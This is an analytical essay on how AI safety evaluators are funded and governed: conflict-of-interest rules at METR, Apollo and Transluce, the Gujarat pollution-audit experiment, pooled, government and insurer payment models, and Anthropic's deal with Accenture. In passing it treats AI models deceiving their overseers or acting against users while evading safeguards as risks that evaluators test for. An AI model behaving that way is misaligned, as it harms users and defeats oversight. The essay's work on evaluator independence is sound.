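Some facts should stay private, including security details and the finances of junior staff. Donors may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, in which case the evaluator can still publish the amount of the gift and whether the donor works for, or owns a large stake in, an AI company. The evaluator should consider refusing a large gift from a donor who won't allow even that.

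### A sample statement

The statement below is for an invented evaluator, Northfield, and an invented AI company, Calder. Readers can use it to calculate a look-through share of at least 14%: 8% directly from Calder and 6% through the foundation (15% of its 40%).

> *Funding and independence: Northfield's assessment of Calder's C4 model, March 2027*
>
> Calder paid no fee for this assessment. In 2026 it gave us free model use worth $400,000 at list price and paid us $240,000 for staff training. Together these made up 8% of our $8 million income, which includes the value of free goods. Our largest funder, the Alder Foundation, gave $3.2 million (40%). It told us that Calder shares made up 15% of its assets on December 31, 2026. Two other funders, who together gave 9% of our income, did not answer our question about AI holdings. We own no AI shares. Five people did the assessment, and none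 owns Calder shares. One worked at Calder until May 2025 and took no part in judging its safeguards. Calder had 14 days to review the draft and could cut confidential information, but it could not veto the report or edit our conclusions. It cut two passages on training methods. Our second finding relies partly on one of them, so readers cannot fully check it. After Calder's comments we corrected one date and changed no conclusions. Calder refused our request to interview its security team.

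## Setting an evaluator's own rules on funding and conflicts

Besides disclosing existing conflicts to readers, an evaluator can adopt rules that prevent conflicts or shield the people who write the report from them. It can adopt eight of the nine rules below on its own. The other, guaranteed publication, needs the company's agreement, but an evaluator can refuse to work with companies that don't agree.

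| Rule | What it closes off | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse company money | Fees, contracts and licences | Fewer tests, or donors pay for them | Free tokens and access remain |
| Refuse gifts from company staff | Pressure from employee donors | Possibly a large part of income | Donors can resign first |
| Cap any one funder | A single funder's threat to leave | Turning away money | Two funders may pass on the same fortune |
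| Bar fees that depend on results | Payment for a kind report | Almost none | The company can still decline to renew |
| Recuse staff with conflicts | Personal ties and interests | Lost expertise | The evaluator excuses a conflict or never hears of it |
| Ban AI shares | Private gain from a kind report | Some staff can't sell | Shares in a rival also create a conflict |
| Waiting period for former company staff | Loyalty to old colleagues | Fewer people to hire | It misses staff about to join a company |
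| Guarantee publication | Suppressed findings | Companies may show less | The company cuts evidence or access |
| Separate board | Managers or investors who put revenue first | Slower decisions | Independent directors lose the vote |

### METR's rules on money

METR's refusal of company money makes it harder for METR to grow. In a fundraising appeal, probably from 2025, METR said that it competes with AI companies for staff, that pay at those companies was rising sharply, and that a lack of funds was limiting its hiring to some degree.

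METR's rule on gifts from company staff was looser then. METR was open to such gifts as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the total was less than half of its funding. On its 2024 revenue of $13.6 million, that would have allowed almost $6.8 million a year. The rule excluded the donors most likely to control METR's access, but an evaluator that received 45% of its income from other employees would still have had good reason not to upset them.

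METR now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of" employees of leading AI companies. The page stating the ban doesn't give a date or reason for the change. METR can afford the ban after its successful fundraising in 2026. Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue under the same ban, though METR's old limit would have allowed that share.

The words "at the direction of" are useful because they also cover an employee who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund. But the ban doesn't cover former employees, so someone could leave Anthropic on Friday with $50 million of shares and donate on Monday. METR could close this gap by extending the ban to anyone who left within the past two years or still owns a large stake.

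An evaluator that refuses gifts only from the assessed firm's staff can still depend on gifts from a rival's staff. Transluce, for example, is assessing OpenAI after taking gifts from Anthropic employees. Its policy requires it to disclose, alongside its findings, any funding from the assessed firm's immediate competitors or their employees, so readers can check whether its report on OpenAI mentions the Anthropic gifts.

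### Capping a single funder

Capping the share of donations that can come from one funder limits funder concentration, but it can deprive an evaluator with one large donor of most of its funding. Since 2022, Epoch AI's stated donations from everyone except Coefficient Giving have totalled $2.2 million. Under a 50% cap, Epoch could have accepted only another $2.2 million from Coefficient, leaving it with $4.4 million to spend instead of $50.1 million.

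*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on its grant from Coefficient, so Redwood would have faced a similar choice. A strict cap might have left OpenAI with one fewer outside investigator after the Hugging Face break-in, and it would not have reduced OpenAI's own influence.

For a young evaluator, a reserve is often a better rule than a cap on any one funder's share. If the evaluator spends $10 million a year and its largest funder provides $6 million, a $6 million reserve gives it a year to replace that funder. It can then phase in a cap as other donors appear. Under either rule, it should count funders that pass on the same family's money, such as Good Ventures and Coefficient, as a single funder.

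### Apollo's rules for paid work

Unlike METR, Apollo Research charges for its assessments, so it needs rules about that payment. The four rules it published in November 2025 prohibit outcome-based fees, separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, assessors with a financial interest in the organisation being assessed, and work that would misrepresent its research.

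| Question | METR | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Does it charge the assessed firm? | No | Yes, generally at fair market value |
| Does it take other money from the firm? | No, though it uses free tokens | No separate grants or investments |
| Does it take gifts from the firm's staff? | No | The published rules don't cover them |
| Which staff conflicts count? | Any that would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | Financial interests |
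| What happens then? | METR reduces the conflict where possible and discloses what remains | Apollo recuses the person |

An honest evaluator loses very little by refusing outcome-based fees, but the contract needs careful drafting. If a company pays the last third of a fee when its model launches, a finding that delays the launch also delays the payment, even though the contract doesn't explicitly tie the payment to the findings. That payment should be due when the evaluator delivers the report.

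Apollo's ban on separate grants stops a company from paying an ordinary fee and then rewarding a favourable report with a donation. The ban also applies to organisations Apollo expects to evaluate, so it covers gifts made before a first contract. But a subscription to Watcher, Apollo's monitoring software, is neither a grant nor an investment, so Apollo could follow all four rules and still sell OpenAI a great deal of software.

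### Conflicts among staff

METR's conflict policy is broader than Apollo's published rules. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, the policy requires METR to record the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on a risk assessment and what those people contributed, then apply its reasonable-outsider test to the whole account.

This is a good test because it can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship or an ongoing job negotiation. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine how an outsider would judge, and people who share a building with AI company employees may find such friendships unremarkable. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. METR could ask a few real outsiders to judge anonymised cases and see whether they agree with its decisions. The passage also covers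 only staff, so it wouldn't catch a donor who owns Anthropic shares.

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic tested the policy, because one team member had been discussing a job there. The question in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers only evaluation staff who *simultaneously* work for the company or a direct competitor, so METR could accurately answer "No", as Bak-Coleman reports. METR disclosed the job talks anyway, but relied on a colleague's review instead of recusing the team member. Recusal would have given more protection, though losing anyone would have hurt so small a team.

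Bak-Coleman gives two more cases that the AEF-1 question doesn't cover. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that either man's past work for OpenAI changed a finding. But the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could easily add a similar look-back period.

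#### Waiting periods and shares

A waiting period goes further than disclosure by keeping former employees off assessments of their old company for a year or two. This is a serious drawback in such a small field, because former employees are often the people who know where to look. A milder rule would let them explain how the company works but leave the verdict to others. American heart associations have a similar rule for writing medical guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panellist with a relevant tie, including one to a competing manufacturer, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

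Conflicts involving staff who leave *for* an AI company are harder to manage. California law makes most promises not to work for a particular employer unenforceable, so an evaluator there can't rely on a ban. It can instead require staff to report job talks with an AI company as soon as they start, and take those staff off any assessment of that company.

Bans on shares need similar care. Transluce itself owns no equity in AI developers. It recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it counts interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant, but it doesn't put a figure on "significant". A flat ban on direct holdings would be clearer, though a recruit from Anthropic might be unable to sell before spring 2027 and would have to be recused until then. The rule should also cover shares in rival developers, since someone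 with OpenAI shares could gain from a harsh report on Anthropic.

### The right to publish

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows how detailed a publication right has to be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

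That restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark. It also means that when an employee describes a problem that was never written down, OpenAI effectively decides whether the public hears about it.

Within weeks, Apollo used its right to speak to complain about its access. According to EconoTimes, the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them doing so. METR had already used a comparable right in November to report Anthropic's redactions. In both cases the public learned about the restriction. But a right to publish doesn't oblige the company to supply useful information, so an evaluator should also negotiate a list of the minimum access it must receive and the right to leave publicly if the company doesn't provide it.

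### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research had said publicly since 2023 that it might change its legal form, and in January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It argues that safety research and tools are far behind what AI risks require, that catching up will take a much larger organisation, and that a company can grow more easily than a nonprofit.

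Apollo funded its product arm through a seed round, an early sale of shares, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo lists no AI developer among the investors, which is consistent with its rule on investments. The new company also bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Donors had funded the nonprofit, so selling the property too cheaply would have passed part of its value to private investors. Apollo's announcement doesn't give the price.

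The change could plausibly make Apollo *more* independent. If hundreds of ordinary businesses bought Watcher, Apollo could afford to lose OpenAI as a customer. Charities also still pay for its governance work and some of its research.

But investors expect a return, which adds to the pressure to sell Watcher to the companies whose models Apollo tests. Investors may also own shares in those companies, and Apollo's rule doesn't cover that.

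An assessed firm could also try to buy the evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Such an offer resembles a job offer to the whole organisation, but it can also make the founders and investors rich. None of Apollo's four published rules covers such offers. A for-profit evaluator could promise not to discuss a sale with a company during an assessment or for a year afterwards.

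#### Mission directors

Apollo's main protection against these pressures is to reserve two board seats, the third and sixth, for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, holds the first of these two seats.

The board had three seats in January, so the other two directors could outvote Kokotajlo. With six seats, the two mission directors would still have only a third of the votes. They can ask difficult questions and resign publicly, which may be enough to stop a bad decision. But Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto or explain who appoints the mission directors or can remove them. A stronger safeguard would require a mission director's consent before Apollo could sell itself, weaken its conflict rules or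 sign a large product contract with a company under assessment.

### What the Forum means by "meaningfully independent"

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter published on September 18, after the chief executives of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. It asks companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, the letter would bar an embedded evaluator from:

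- being owned or governed by a leading AI company
- having other significant commercial business with one
- accepting any payment or reward that depends on its findings

The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report. An evaluator paid by the firm it assesses can't arrange that alone.

The letter's ban on other business is stricter than Apollo's own rules. A large sale of Watcher to OpenAI while Apollo was embedded there would breach it, although the letter doesn't define "significant". The letter is otherwise fairly permissive. It lets companies pay for their own assessments, and lets evaluators accept gifts from company staff and grants from foundations that own AI shares. It might also allow an AI company to make a small investment in an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April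 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement because of the stake alone.

A stricter version would apply to some of the people who signed the letter, including the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI. Transluce also founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. This may help explain why staff gifts are allowed, but the other signatories include the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. All of them signed in a personal capacity.

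### Rules that still exist mostly on paper

The job talks and the disputes over access at Anthropic and OpenAI tested METR's rules, and the public can see how they turned out. There is much less evidence about the other rules. METR may have turned down company money or staff gifts many times, but outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was ever difficult. Its ban on staff gifts will face a harder test once more Anthropic employees can give away their shares. METR could then publish the number and total value of the gifts it refused, without naming the donors.

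Apollo could let outsiders check its ban on outcome-based fees by publishing the standard payment clause from its contracts. The mission directors will matter most when a profitable deal conflicts with an assessment, and Apollo could promise now to report any vote in which one of them dissents. Neither Apollo's published rules nor Transluce's policy includes a waiting period.

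## Choosing who pays and who selects the evaluator

An evaluator can refuse gifts and recuse staff, but it can't stop a company from hiring a more agreeable evaluator. Preventing that requires changing who makes four decisions that people often lump together as "who pays".

| Decision | What the assessed firm could do if it made this decision |
|---|---|
| Who provides the money | Cut the evaluator's future income |
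| Who selects the evaluator | Pick a lenient one, or pass over a strict one |
| Who sets the fee | Pay too little for careful work, or so much that the evaluator is afraid to lose the contract |
| Who can end the engagement | Dismiss the evaluator before it reports, or decline to renew |

A firm can provide the money without making the other three decisions. Bak-Coleman points out that the idea of embedded evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. American plant operators cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees, which they have to pay even if they dislike their inspector. The commission employs the inspectors and decides who goes to which plant.

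A firm can also have a say in who evaluates it without paying the evaluator. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for its embedded pilot, but OpenAI agreed to work with Transluce and must approve the staff it sends. According to Transluce, the pilot lasts only six weeks, so any decision about further work will come soon after it, and taking no fee doesn't protect Transluce from that decision.

### The Gujarat experiment

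The best evidence on changing who pays and who selects the evaluator comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper: no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

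Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 in the usual system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

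1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
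4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in both systems. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it, and the last two rows are for particles in boiler smoke.

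| Measure | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had apparently been inventing numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the table shows that auditors still invented some numbers.

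Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

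This result is less certain than the one on false reports. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants in the usual system. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call the figures far from definitive.

#### Which part worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in the system got all of them. Testing each part separately would have taken many more plants.

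The parts of the Gujarat reform also support one another. A plant that chooses its auditor can still shop for a lenient one, even if a central pool pays the fee. If higher pay were the only change, auditors would probably keep the extra money or return part of it to the plant as a kickback, since nobody would check their work. Random assignment without adequate pay would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements. An AI company that adopted only the central pool therefore could not cite Gujarat as evidence that its system worked.

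Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses mattered. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

### What differs for AI

Random selection requires several eligible evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. OpenAI's embedded programme has four organisations with different specialisms. Suppose three evaluators are qualified to judge whether a model might deceive its overseers, but one sells software to the assessed firm and another depends on gifts from a rival's staff. Excluding those two would leave only one evaluator to select.

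Training more evaluators would help. Meanwhile, a body outside the company could assign work from a short list, publish its reasons and exclude evaluators with serious conflicts. It could also lengthen the assignments. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year when an auditor has to learn a complicated client, and a company that trains frontier models is surely one.

Repeat checks are also harder in AI evaluation. Two people can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare milligrams, but AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, as Cotra's criticism of the word "auditing" implies. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was so uncertain that a second evaluator's estimate of 1.5 times instead of two would not have justified cutting METR's pay for inaccuracy. A bonus for agreeing with other evaluators could also reward copying the usual view.

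Checks can work for narrower tasks. A company could keep a frozen copy of the model and a log of each test, so that a second evaluator can rerun a sample of the tests later. The rerun would catch invented or badly run tests, but not a poor choice of tests.

Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator could punish them. Even a perfectly independent evaluation of an AI model may have little effect if no one has to act on it.

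### Five ways to pay

The options for AI divide the four decisions differently. The table describes typical versions, since a law or contract could change any cell.

| Option | Who provides the money | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the fee | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the firm | The assessed firm | The firm | The firm and the evaluator | The firm |
| Industry pool | Several AI companies, sometimes with donors | The pool's managers | The managers | The managers; a company can stop contributing |
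| Clearinghouse | AI companies that join | The clearinghouse | Best set by the clearinghouse | A company could leave if membership is voluntary |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, which employs the testers | The government, through the budget | The government; a company can withdraw voluntary access |
| Insurer | The insurer, from premiums the firm pays | The insurer | The insurer and the evaluator | The insurer; the firm can change insurer |

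#### Payment by the firm

Having the AI company pay for its own evaluation is the quickest option because it needs no new institution. The company that creates the risk also bears the cost, and evaluation can grow with the company's revenue instead of depending on donations.

Several American proposals would build on it by using independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers. Supporters argue that these bodies would understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition would keep their standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five such organisations.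 Certification there would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Licensing certifiers doesn't remove that problem, as Gujarat's licensed auditors showed, and the history of bond ratings suggests the same. Competition could make it worse, since a developer that can choose among five certifiers needs only one that is easy to satisfy.

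#### Industry-funded pools

A pooled fund takes contributions from several sources and lets its managers choose who receives the money. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors.

In the best case, no single company can punish an evaluator. Suppose five companies each promise a fund $20 million a year for three years. If one dislikes a report and refuses to renew, the fund loses a fifth of its income, but only after the three years end. The fund's managers can then spread the loss across all grants instead of passing it to the evaluator that wrote the report.

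The main weakness of a shared fund is that its contributors may all want lenient evaluators. They can also keep the fund small. The AI Safety Fund's first $10 million is about 1% of what Anthropic alone now expects to invest in evaluation capacity over five years.

Managers from outside the industry can reduce the first risk. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, initially ran the AI Safety Fund, and a proposal published in Tech Policy Press cites this as a precedent for a larger pool. Outside management could also ease the competition law concerns that can arise when rivals pool resources. The proposal would set entry requirements for assessors, including good internal security and experience of attacking models to find flaws. It would also create a list of approved evaluation methods, to be updated as the technology changes. Developers should not control that list, because they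 could keep awkward tests off it.

A pool may also leave the assessed firm to choose its evaluator. If companies could spend the pool's money on any evaluator they liked, they would keep nearly all of their influence.

#### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies would fund the system through fees. This proposal comes closest to the Gujarat reform because it changes how auditors are chosen as well as how they are paid.

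It would also go further than the rules for American financial auditors. Under a 2002 law, a separate oversight body decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the law left that out.

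The fee system's main weakness is that it is opt-in, and a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. Congress could make joining a condition of selling AI to the federal government, which would be a stronger incentive than good publicity. The clearinghouse would also need standards for accrediting auditors, and it would have considerable power over which evaluators survive. Its own staff would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as the auditors'.

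#### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need the assessed firm's money, and its staff can have security clearance for tests that private evaluators shouldn't run. The US centre for testing AI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were not yet public, according to PYMNTS. A legislature could also give such an institute the legal power to demand access, a power no charity has.

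The weakness is political control. The Trump administration reorganised and renamed the American centre. Fortune (2025) reported that Britain's institute had changed direction early that year and would no longer monitor bias in AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, said the government appeared to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. The institute may have had good reasons to concentrate on security. But a government can remove a whole subject from testing by changing an evaluator's remit, without altering any report.

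The Federation of American Scientists favors private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence. Multi-year budgets would help a government institute resist threats to its funding, but ministers could still change its leaders or priorities. A government promoting its national AI industry may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

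#### Insurers

AI Frontiers recommends making AI developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire strict evaluators and charge risky developers more.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that crash-tests cars, is a working example. Its funding comes from car insurers, which pay claims when their customers crash. It buys most of its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't withhold a model or send a specially strengthened one. In 2012 it introduced a harder test, in which a front corner of the car hits a barrier, and only three of the first eleven cars earned one of the top two ratings.

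Manufacturers responded by strengthening their cars, but not always on the passenger's side, which the institute wasn't testing. When it later tested that side on seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, only one did as well. AI developers can train for a familiar test in much the same way, so even an independently funded evaluator needs to change its tests.

Car testing has two advantages over AI evaluation. First, testers can buy the cars they test, but an AI evaluator can't buy an unreleased model. Compulsory insurance might solve this, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that withheld access. Second, crashes are common enough for insurers to learn which cars are dangerous, but insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

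Insurers would also bear only part of a very large loss. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage and is insured for up to $1 billion, the expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer's expected share is only $1 million. If the same model also causes $200 million of ordinary claims every year, the insurer has far more reason to pay for tests of the faults behind those claims. A developer could also shop for a lenient insurer, although that insurer would at least be risking its own capital.

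Insurers may also have ties to evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member, is a co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, according to the signatures on the AI Evaluator Forum letter. If that insurer considers hiring METR for an assessment, he should take no part in the decision.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic says Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's share need not all go to Accenture.

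Anthropic pays for the work and chose the evaluator, Accenture. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but isn't using either because neither exists yet. That is fair for embedded evaluation on this scale, though small pools and government institutes do exist. Even if a pool paid Accenture's fees, Anthropic would still make two of the four decisions if it kept the right to choose and dismiss the evaluator.

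Accenture has an advantage over a small nonprofit because it doesn't need this contract. If Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion, the fees would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A nonprofit with $10 million a year would be hurt far more by losing a client that size.

Accenture also has an interest in Anthropic beyond the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. Accenture helps other businesses adopt the models it will now evaluate, so a damaging report could hurt its own sales.

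Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer and, according to Stanciuc, has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This gives Accenture some bargaining power, since Anthropic would not want to lose it over a dispute about access. But Accenture might prefer to use that power to get better prices or get products earlier, and the relationship gives both companies a reason to avoid embarrassing each other.

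Regardless of the quality of its work, Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum letter that an evaluator have no other significant business with a leading AI company.

Anthropic could improve the arrangement without waiting for a new law:

- It could put several years of fees into an account that an outside trustee controls, so that it can't stop payment after a harsh report.
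- The trustee, not Anthropic, could decide whether to renew or replace Accenture, and publish the reasons.
- Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators away from staff who sell Claude services, and make sure their pay and promotion don't depend on those sales.
- Both companies could publish the total value of their business with each other, including what Accenture pays for Claude.

METR could be a useful comparison because it also works inside Anthropic but takes no fee. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If METR and Faculty separately assessed some of the same evidence, readers could see whether the evaluator with commercial ties was consistently more lenient.

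### Rules in Illinois and the EU

Once yearly audits begin in 2028 under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer can no longer avoid scrutiny by cancelling an audit. But if it can change auditors after an unfavourable report, auditors will still face much of the commercial pressure. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could strike off the outside firms that did them.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with evaluations of individual models. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, suitable security and a confidentiality agreement. A signatory must give them adequate access and time, and can't store or analyse the inputs and outputs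 of their tests without permission. That last rule makes it harder for a company to train its models on an evaluator's private questions.

The developer still finds and appoints the evaluator. It can also go without one if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A developer that offered a low fee or unattractive terms might find no evaluator and so go without one, though it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when assessing the risk. Publishing the terms of the call would let outsiders judge whether the search was serious.

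The Digital Services Act, another EU law, has more exact rules on independence. It requires very large online platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. The law also bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten years in a row with the same platform. Lawmakers could copy these terms for AI, but they would also need to cover what the evaluator buys from the firm it assesses. A ban on selling services to Anthropic wouldn't cover Accenture's use of Claude Code, because Accenture is the customer.
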